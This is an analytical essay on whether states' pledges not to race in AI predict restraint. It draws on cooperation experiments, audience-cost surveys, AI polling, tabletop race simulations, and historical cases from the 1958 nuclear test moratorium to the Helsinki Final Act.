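Experiments can isolate the effect of a promise by randomly assigning who makes or hears one. Nobody can isolate that effect for real governments, because other things always change when they make a promise. The limitation is that the experiments study people playing for small sums or voters judging a hypothetical president.

### Talking before a prisoner's dilemma

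In theory, talk should change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Psychologists have known since the late 1950s that this prediction fails. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results from prisoner's dilemmas and similar games. Talking raised cooperation by a d of 1.01, where

d = (average with talk − average without talk) / standard deviation

and the standard deviation measures how much individual players differ. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average player who could talk was more cooperative than about 84% of those who couldn't. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

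Balliet found that face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, but written messages raised it by only 0.46. The average player who exchanged written messages was more cooperative than 68% of players who could not communicate. A summit declaration is a written message, and few of the people who approve one have discussed it with a rival.

Talk also helped more in larger groups. This finding may not apply to the New Delhi declaration because, unlike members of a laboratory group, most of the 87 countries that endorsed it have no activity to restrain. In repeated games, whether players talked before or during the game made no detectable difference. One early conversation may therefore be enough when the same people keep playing, but governments rarely keep the same people for long.

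A much larger review, *Institutions and cooperation*, covers six decades of research and 229,528 participants. Communication and sanctions raised cooperation most among the nine features it examines. The AI summits involved much communication but no sanctions.

He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tested three explanations for why talking increases cooperation. Talking may make players feel closer, let them judge whether a partner is cooperative, or let them make promises they then don't want to break. In their experiment, face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attributed about 74% of this, or 41 points, to judging the partner. The published version attributes more of the increase to promises, but still not the largest share.

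What people say in laboratory experiments mostly reveals what they were already going to do. That would help a forecaster, but it depends on seeing the speaker's face and manner, and on the speaker being the one who decides. Neither condition holds when a foreign ministry spokesperson reads out an agreed line. Trump and Xi did meet three times in 2026, but each leads a government that may act differently from him.

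Talk works even better when players' interests mostly coincide. Charness tested Aumann's objection that even in a stag hunt, a promise gives the listener no information. Without messages, players chose the cooperative move 35% of the time. Senders who had signalled that move then made it 94% of the time. But messages helped less when senders had to choose their move before sending a message, like a government that has already ordered chips before it goes to a summit.

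Players in laboratory experiments also learn exactly what their partner did, usually within minutes, while a government may wait years to find out what AI systems a rival was training, or never find out.

### Threats, promises and an imaginary president

Audience costs are hard to see in real politics, because a leader who expects a heavy penalty for breaking a promise will avoid making it. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by using surveys. Americans read about a country that invades its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to send troops and then didn't. Approval of the president was 16 points lower after the empty threat than after staying out. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72% said it was because the president had said one thing and done another.

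If people dislike inconsistency itself, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a fight and then joins it. That case is much closer to a government that disavows a race and then speeds up. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In?* in 2014 with 2,226 Americans recruited online. They randomly assigned participants to six versions of a similar invasion story. In two versions, the president explained a change of course by citing new information, which military experts supported.

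| What the president said first | What the president did | Approved | Approved when the president cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

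The penalty was 22 points for breaking the threat (51 against 29) and 12 points for breaking the promise to stay out (53 against 41). The second result differs from the weak or absent penalties Yoder reports, perhaps because this president's promise was aimed at Americans at least as much as at the foreign country. Levy and colleagues suspect the penalty was smaller for the promise because people heard it as "we will stay out for now". They also found that respondents were 8 points more likely to assume, without being told, that a president who went in had learned something new.

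The last column matters most for AI. When the president cited new information, the penalty for breaking the promise shrank to 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A president who wanted to drop a promise of restraint in AI could nearly always find new information to cite, since a Chinese company releases a better model every few months.

The same figures suggest that endorsing a race could bind a leader more than disavowing one. A president who vows to win and then slows down is backing out, which lost almost twice as much support as the reverse. However, a president who backed out and cited new information had more support than one who had never made a threat (65% against 51%). If this carries over to AI, which nobody has shown, the White House could gain support by abandoning its plan to win the race, provided it had convincing evidence of danger.

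### Why historians rarely see the penalty

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They give four reasons. Leaders avoid threats that would commit them unambiguously. Voters care more about the policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. They also care about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat. Authoritarian opponents don't think about a democracy's voters in the way the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard classify the Suez crisis of 1956 as a case where a democracy made clear threats, backed down and went unpunished at home.

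They also doubt that surveys like Tomz's resemble real politics. A respondent reads about the threat and the retreat within a minute, so the contradiction is hard to miss. News coverage may not report the two together.

The usual reply is that if the penalty is heavy, leaders don't bluff, so historians find few who suffered it. Snyder and Borghard accept that this can happen but think it doesn't justify setting the historical record aside, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and researchers can examine what followed.

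Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, took up the fourth reason. They told 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader in a dispute over a US military base. When the leader made a threat and then did nothing, respondents put the leader's approval at home 28.6 points lower than when there had been no threat. So people on the receiving end of a threat do expect a leader to lose support at home for bluffing. The expected drop was similar for a democracy (27.1 points) and a dictatorship (30.0), so outsiders wouldn't necessarily dismiss a Chinese promise just because China has no competitive elections. But the respondents were ordinary Americans, while Snyder and Borghard were writing about authoritarian leaders.

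The second reason has held up better. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012), an experiment on trade agreements, found that people with firm views on trade mostly judged the policy and cared little whether it broke an agreement, while people without firm views minded the breach. *Trade Rage* (Clark 2021) found that Americans disapproved of a president for threatening tariffs but generally supported backing down, apparently because they didn't want to pay the tariffs. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva 2019) similarly argues that most Americans don't want a war with a nuclear power, so a president who dropped a threat of war against North Korea would not look incompetent.

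Voters also forgave inconsistency when new information gave them a good reason for the new policy. Audience costs probably exist, but they are small compared with the effect of voters' opinions of the policy itself, and vague wording makes them smaller. Few of the historical threats were as vague as "AI should not be a race".

### Do observers believe a costly signal?

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, found that sunk costs didn't change how credible receivers considered threats, although in theory costly signals should be more convincing than words. The signals did carry information, because more determined senders were more likely to pay an extra cost.

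Quek later tested all four kinds of costly signal and found that each could improve credibility when the cost was high. Only reducible costs, which the sender partly recovers by keeping its word, also worked when the cost was low. The two results are in some tension, but they suggest that a modest sacrifice often goes unnoticed. Britain's £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and public services might well be such a sacrifice.

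Signals of restraint can also fail to convince people. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as good evidence of hostility, but did not take the removal of even a large part as a friendly act. They seem to have required stronger evidence of friendliness than of hostility.

This gives governments less reason to make sacrifices to signal restraint in AI, because they might get no credit for them. China may be an example. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, reports that 74% of Americans do not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, and only 4% trust it a great deal. A forecaster shouldn't dismiss a signal just because the public does, since it can be informative even if hardly anyone believes it. A government that sends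 no signal may simply expect to be ignored.

### Would voters punish a government for racing?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested how voters react to a broken promise about an AI race. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 measured voters' views of the race itself.

Americans want their country to lead in AI. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 22% thought it not too important or not at all important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes public opinion as broadly in line with the White House's talk of a race. But in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found that even people who rated American dominance as very important preferred to have multinational bodies and public-private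 partnerships govern AI.

When asked to choose, most people polled favour rules on AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. The AI Policy Institute, whose polling supports its case for AI safety policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters that June for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either a ban or no rules. In a University of Maryland survey, 74% of respondents favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons after reading arguments for and against it, down from 81% in 2024.

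Polls find more support for AI development when they mention a rival country. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in which 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons, and 53% did if another country was building them. America's New Majority Project asked people about the speed of AI development before and after they considered China becoming the leader, and support for going as fast as possible rose from 19% to 33%. Asking the same people twice makes it easier for them to guess what the pollster is looking for, and even after considering China, two thirds did not choose maximum speed.

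Both shifts are 14 points, slightly more than the 12 that the imaginary president lost by breaking a promise to stay out. The questions are too different to subtract one number from the other. Still, a president who broke a promise of restraint and blamed China would probably lose little support, and might lose none.

A proper test could adapt Levy and colleagues' design. Respondents would read about a president who promises either not to race for superintelligence or to win the race, and who later funds a crash programme. Half would also read that China had started its own. Researchers would then compare disapproval of the two presidents. If they measured only disapproval of the president who broke a promise, they couldn't separate voters who mind the breach from voters who dislike racing. Either group could restrain a government, but only the first would show that the promise had an effect.

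The closest existing studies address other questions. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment that showed people different arguments about a US–China arms race, and concludes that warnings about its dangers need to explain the policy trade-offs. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu ran a pilot with 199 Americans, who were less willing to have the government encourage a technology if a competitor country owned it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, of the seven countries it covers, support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chinese citizens who favour regulation cannot vote out a government that races, though leaders there may still worry about public opinion.

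### Forty-three simulated races

Role-playing exercises let people make agreements about AI and then break them. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

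Each turn represents two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or launching a cyber attack, and divides its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. Teams can keep either choice secret. They all commit before seeing what the others have done, and a facilitator works out the results, partly by rolling dice. Towards the end, teams may be able to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

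Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. These games had 20 to 60 players each. The others usually had 8 to 12, from groups such as AI companies, think tanks, insurers and university courses. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to do so.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly, and teams often broke the agreements they made. Under an optional rule, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it would comply with the treaty. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity would not. Stronger verification made cheating harder, but teams that started negotiating near the end of the game rarely had time to agree on it. In one example, the team playing Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI before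 all the safety research is complete, then keeps advancing AI in secret.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that no team delayed deploying transformative AI over imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew about the risks, and in nearly every game at least one team advocated for safety. Teams did sometimes pause development before AI reached human level, and those games often ended better.

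These results are a poor basis for a forecast. The three facilitators designed and ran the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The paper reports that agreements were few and defections common but doesn't count either. Asking a team in private whether it wants to cheat also suggests the idea.

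The players were also mostly Western. Facilitators held 21 games in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China. Players often portrayed the Chinese government as steadier and more careful about safety than the American one, which is evidence about how these players imagine Beijing.

A team that cheats on the last turn of a game also never has to deal with the other teams again. Governments normally have to keep dealing with each other, so they have more reason to keep their word. A government that expected AI to put it permanently ahead of everyone else would be an exception, and the game may be a fair model of that case. Outside the game, Anthropic has postponed a training run, though that is easier than shelving a finished system that would win the race.

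Even a complete record of these games couldn't show whether promises predict restraint, because teams weren't randomly assigned to make them. Teams that signed treaties may have been more cautious from the start, and those that broke their treaties may still have raced less than teams that never signed. A facilitator could test this by having a randomly chosen half of the groups publicly declare on the first turn that they won't race, then comparing how much research all the teams put into capability and safety.

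## Earlier pledges of restraint between states

For decades, states have promised each other restraint over arms, tariffs and the treatment of their own citizens, and outsiders have recorded how those states then behaved. These records cover a much longer period than the three years since the Bletchley summit.

### Why high compliance can mislead

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without anyone forcing them to. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that enforcement matters little. They argued that governments usually fall short because of vague wording, a lack of capacity or an unforeseen change, and that consultation works better than punishment.

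Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments choose what to promise. They describe a school board member who wants to cut music spending. Her district's orchestra has lost 75% of its rehearsals, yet it makes about as few mistakes as the orchestra in a district that cut nothing. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but a count of mistakes wouldn't show whether her orchestra had switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn, as it may have done.

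For a treaty, the equivalent of a difficult piece is what Downs and colleagues call depth:

depth = what a government would have done without the treaty − what the treaty allows

If a country plans to build 1,000 missiles and signs a treaty that allows 1,000, it can comply without changing its plans. The SALT agreements of the 1970s, the first American and Soviet limits on long-range nuclear weapons, came close to this. The 1972 agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at the existing level. The 1979 agreement would still have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%.

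Deeper promises need stronger enforcement, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge a 100% tariff. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of a two-period trade war is enough to make both keep the agreement. Deeper cuts need longer trade wars, and even the threat of a permanent one can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These numbers depend on invented payoffs, but when governments agreed to lower more trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much easier to retaliate against a country that broke the rules.

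The theory fits the arms treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s less well, because they required deep cuts but had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what Moscow would have built without the treaties. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since whenever governments voluntarily kept a treaty requiring deep cuts, its defenders could say those governments no longer wanted the weapons.

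On this measure, most AI declarations have no depth at all.

### One IMF promise and two answers

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of a promise from the reasons for making it. The best-known attempt studied Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary trade and services. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that accepting it made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

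*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the years observed, and other members had them in 76%. But signatories had mostly changed before they signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signature. The IMF encourages a country to sign once it has removed its restrictions, so the signature partly records a change that has already happened.

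Simmons had controlled for measurable differences, such as economic growth. Von Stein also wanted to control for differences that nobody can measure, such as a finance minister's private conversion to free markets. In simplified form, her model has two parts:

- A government signs if (measured reasons + u) is greater than 0.
- It restricts payments if (measured reasons + effect of signing + e) is greater than 0.

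The term u stands for unmeasured influences on signing, and e for unmeasured influences on restricting payments. If governments that are unusually keen to sign are also unusually reluctant to restrict payments, u and e are negatively correlated, and an ordinary comparison attributes the effect of that reluctance to signing. Von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 among signatories. After she allowed for it, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

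Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed the method. They showed that most of the gap between the two estimates came from choices other than the correction for selection, such as how each model handled time. When they switched off that correction in von Stein's model, the estimated effect rose by only about 4 points. They then matched 42 to 47 countries that signed with countries that didn't, on past restrictions and many other characteristics. A year after signing, the signatories were 24 points less likely to have restrictions.

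Neither side has a decisive answer. Pairing countries can't remove unmeasured differences between them, and the 24-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43. Simmons and Hopkins also argue that a treaty can both select governments that would behave well anyway and make them keep their commitments later. Von Stein's evidence of selection doesn't rule that out.

Both sides of the argument think signatories differed from other countries, so forecasters don't need to settle it. The signature was informative because the IMF checked a country's record before encouraging it to sign. AI summits have no such check, so an endorsement is much weaker evidence.

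### Human rights treaties that governments signed and broke

Some promises attract governments that are unlikely to keep them. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) compared 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state every year from 1 (systematic terror) to 5 (rare repression), mainly using US State Department reports, and counted how many of six core UN human rights treaties it had ratified.

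States that had ratified more human rights treaties were, if anything, more repressive, even after allowing for wealth, democracy, population and past repression. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that ratifying can reduce the pressure on a government, because one that has just signed looks respectable.

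The claim that ratification shielded repression is the weaker part of their argument. The harmful effect lost statistical significance once they controlled for differences between years, and they could not tell whether ratification encouraged repression or whether governments that ratified were already getting worse. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors had also become stricter, and that after correcting for this, states that ratified treaties tended to treat people better. The safer conclusion is that ratification alone was a poor guide to conduct.

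States whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations repressed people less, and this result held after controlling for year. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think activists use human rights treaties to shame governments that never meant to keep them. But membership could also reflect a freer society, because repressive states make it hard to join organisations.

### How the G7 and G20 earn high marks

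AI declarations look more like the communiqués of the G7 and G20, two groups of large economies, than like treaties. Researchers at the University of Toronto have scored how well governments keep G7 promises since 1996. A government gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. They turn the average score S into a percentage:

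P = 50 × (S + 1)

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives G7 members an average compliance score of +0.61, or 80%, for the year after the 2025 summit. Scores for the three previous summits were between 90% and 96%.

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92% with the G7's AI promises, compared with 78% for all subjects, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But the 92% rests on only four promises, and two of them would be hard to break. In one, leaders said they would "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and compliance was 100%. In the other, they said they would "aim to rally all partners" around their approach, and compliance was 94%.

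Several features of the method push scores up:

- Half marks are easy to get. A government that has started work on every promise and finished nothing scores 50%.
- Old policies count. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) accepts a promise to continue past behaviour as a commitment, on the grounds that it limits the freedom to change.
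- Researchers score only a few promises, and favour ones that governments can at least partly keep within a year. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, chose 13 of 174.

These choices make sense for learning whether summits lead to any action, but they make the scores a bad measure of restraint. Suppose a government promises to continue nine programmes it already runs and to cap the size of its largest AI models, then keeps every promise except the cap. Its average is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, which converts to a score of 90%.

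The two AI promises scored after the 2025 summit were to sustain investment in helping small firms adopt AI and to use AI in energy systems. Both scored 88%. Keeping these promises means using more AI, so a high score doesn't measure restraint and may even accompany racing.

Stricter assessments have been less favorable. In *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?*, von Furstenberg and Daniels concluded that leaders kept their economic promises better than cynics would expect but not nearly as well as they should. They estimated that governments delivered about a third of what they had promised at the first fifteen summits.

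The scores are more useful for comparing governments. The United States scored 27% on the promises of the G20's 2024 summit in Rio, the lowest of any member, while the average was 70%. President Biden had agreed to those promises, but President Trump was in office for most of the scoring period. On the G7 promises of June 2025, which Trump had agreed to, the United States scored 73%. The gap isn't due only to the change of president, because the two lists of promises differ, but it suggests that a new leader may not keep even the modest promises of a predecessor.

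### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and urged the United States and Britain to follow. Both continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to begin in Geneva. All three countries hurried to test what they could before that date. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, and then all three stopped.

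The testing moratorium consisted of separate announcements, with no signed agreement or agreed inspections, and the pledges became looser over time. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

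At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests in just over two months, including the largest explosion anyone has ever produced. A series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test.

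The moratorium had held for 34 months, a respectable record for an informal pledge between enemies. It probably lasted because each side expected the other to resume testing if it did. It failed partly because testing became more valuable as the pause went on and weapons designers accumulated designs that needed a test. Foreign instruments could detect a large explosion but not the preparations for one, so whichever government resumed testing first would gain a head start. There was also room to dispute what counted as a test. During the pause, American scientists at Los Alamos ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which the US government did not regard as tests.

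President Kennedy said in 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 avoided the need for inspection by banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. The three governments kept that promise, but underground testing remained legal, and both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the development of weapons.

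### Giving up biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He later extended the pledge to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army had destroyed its stockpile by 1973.

Nixon's pledge to give up biological weapons is the clearest case in this section of a government statement that predicted restraint. He did not demand a matching Soviet promise, and no foreign inspectors checked American compliance. The pledge required little sacrifice because American planners thought germs had limited military use. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how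 to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Giving up the programme therefore served American interests even if no other country did the same.

Not every official honored the pledge. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against President Nixon's orders. The amount was militarily trivial, but the episode shows how a clear public promise helps legislators, who could compare the CIA's inventory with Nixon's order.

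The announcement also helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The world learned most of the truth only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

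Moscow evidently valued these weapons more than Washington did, and had little risk of being caught. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before he moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's announcement was a lie. A sincere pledge that outsiders could not verify may therefore have given the Soviet Union no reason to stop, although claiming not to have believed it is also a convenient excuse.

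### Helsinki, 1975

The Helsinki Final Act is the best example of a weak text that later caused trouble for governments that signed it. The United States, Canada and almost every European state, 35 countries in all, signed it in August 1975. It was explicitly not a treaty. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return it agreed to language on human rights, including freedom of thought and easier contact between families across the Iron Curtain. Soviet leaders expected to ignore the human rights language, and Soviet newspapers printed the whole text.

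In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded a group in Moscow to record Soviet violations of the Helsinki Final Act. Charter 77, a human rights petition in Czechoslovakia, cited the Act the following January. Both groups asked their governments only to keep promises those governments had already made, which made it awkward to call the activists traitors. The Act also provided for follow-up meetings, and at Belgrade in 1977 and Madrid from 1980, Western diplomats raised the cases of individual prisoners in front of Soviet diplomats.

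In the short run, the promise did not predict restraint. Soviet police arrested Orlov in 1977, and he spent years in a labour camp and then in exile. By 1982 so few members of the Moscow group were still free that it disbanded. This changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who began releasing political prisoners in the late 1980s. Václav Havel, who helped write Charter 77, became president of Czechoslovakia at the end of 1989.

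Political scientists disagree about how much the Final Act contributed to political change. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite a 2001 study by Daniel Thomas, who argued that activists turned an empty commitment into real change. Sceptics can point to economic decline, the cost of the arms race and Gorbachev's decisions, any of which might have been enough to cause it. The text probably influenced what dissidents asked for and gave foreign governments a reason to listen to them, but for a decade it also helped the police identify people to arrest.

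### China and the nuclear arms race

China denies being in a nuclear arms race much as its spokespeople reject one in AI. It stated in its 2006 defence white paper that it had never entered a nuclear arms race with any other country and never would, and officials have repeated this ever since.

For a long time, the statement matched what China did. China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 and then kept a small arsenal for half a century, while the superpowers each built tens of thousands of warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had 290 warheads in January 2019 and 600 in January 2025. In 2021, researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in three fields. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

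Beijing does not publish a figure. It replies that it keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires and has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It also says that the United States and Russia have far more of these weapons and should make cuts before asking others to. It is right about the difference in numbers. SIPRI put the American military stockpile at about 3,700 warheads in 2025 and Russia's at about 4,300.

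Whether the growth contradicts the denial depends on what counts as a race. If racing means trying to match the largest arsenal, China's 600 warheads are far too few to suggest it. But many Western analysts think China is expanding because it fears that American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons could leave it unable to retaliate. If they are right, China is racing in the broader sense of speeding up for fear of falling behind. The "minimum" also rises whenever a rival's defences improve, so almost any increase is compatible with the promise.

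A forecaster who relied on this statement in 2006 would have been right for more than a decade and then badly wrong. The wording stayed the same while the arsenal doubled, so the forecaster could have seen the change in satellite images but not in the statement.

### What separated the pledges that held

| Pledge | Could outsiders check it? | Value of what the government gave up | Did rivals reciprocate? | Could domestic groups use it? | Result |
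|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Large tests, but not preparations | High and growing | Yes, until 1961 | Little in the Soviet Union | Held for 34 months |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes, from a distance | Moderate, since underground tests continued | Yes | Hardly needed | Held |
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Not by foreign inspectors | Low | No, and Nixon didn't require it | Yes, in Congress | Held, apart from the CIA's toxin |
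| Soviet promise in the Biological Weapons Convention | No | High, in Moscow's view | Yes, but Soviet scientists doubted it | No | Broken in secret |
| Soviet human rights promises, 1975 | Partly, through activists and journalists | High for a one-party state | Not the main issue | Yes, at great personal risk | Broken for about a decade, then increasingly kept |
| China's nuclear statement | Silos, but not intentions | Low at first, then higher | No agreed limits | No | Held or not, depending on the definition |

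Whether a government keeps a pledge of restraint seems to depend most on how much it values what it gives up. The United States kept its promise to renounce biological weapons without foreign inspection because it hardly wanted them. Verification matters more when a government still wants what it has renounced. Other states could monitor the nuclear test ban but not the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union kept only the test ban.

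Governments can keep a promise for a while because others are keeping it too, but this also makes the promise fragile. When one government resumed testing, the others were free to do the same. Domestic groups work slowly, and they succeed only if the government can't silence them or eventually stops trying to.

Six pledges are too few to estimate how often such promises hold. People also remember these six because they succeeded or failed dramatically, and governments have surely made many less memorable promises that changed nothing.

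### Which of these features AI statements have

Most statements about an AI race concern something valuable, and outsiders can't check them. Budgets and export rules are often public, and satellites can spot a large data centre, as they spotted China's silos. But satellite images can't show whether the computers inside are training a frontier model or serving ordinary customers. A pause in AI would also have the weakness of the 1958 moratorium, because researchers could keep developing methods during the pause and use them once it ended.

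A few narrower statements, such as Biden and Xi's agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, look more like Nixon's. That agreement probably required neither side to give up much so, judging by history, both countries are likely to keep it even though nobody can verify compliance.

AI declarations also mostly lack reciprocity, because governments endorse the same text without making their own restraint depend on a rival's. The Busan trade deal came closer, since each side could see immediately whether the other had suspended its export rules. But neither government agreed to slow its own AI development.

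Domestic groups in some countries can use AI promises to press those who made them. British parliamentarians, for example, have quoted the Seoul commitments against Google. Chinese citizens have much less room to do this, so any pressure on Beijing would have to come mainly from abroad. The AI summits also have not copied the follow-up meetings where governments had to answer for specific failures, which were the part of Helsinki that helped activists most. Each summit has produced a new text, and none has reviewed each country's compliance with the previous one.

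### Where the comparison fails

The states in these cases controlled the weapons they promised to limit. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a president who sincerely promises restraint may still need a law to make the promise effective. A nuclear test is also easier to define than an AI race because it involves an explosion, whereas AI improves through thousands of small changes, and programmers, doctors and armies use many of the same models. Because of these civilian uses, a government would lose far more by giving up frontier AI than by giving up anthrax.

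The timescale may be the biggest difference. Helsinki took more than a decade to produce much visible change inside the Soviet Union. If AI keeps improving at its present speed, a promise that takes that long to bind could be too late to influence the decisions it was meant to affect.

American leaders gave up biological weapons partly because germs might harm the side that used them, and partly because American research could teach others to make them. Some AI researchers say superintelligence carries both risks. If the leaders of the United States and China came to agree, they would no longer want it, and promises not to race would be much easier to keep. Their spending and export controls suggest that neither government believes this yet.
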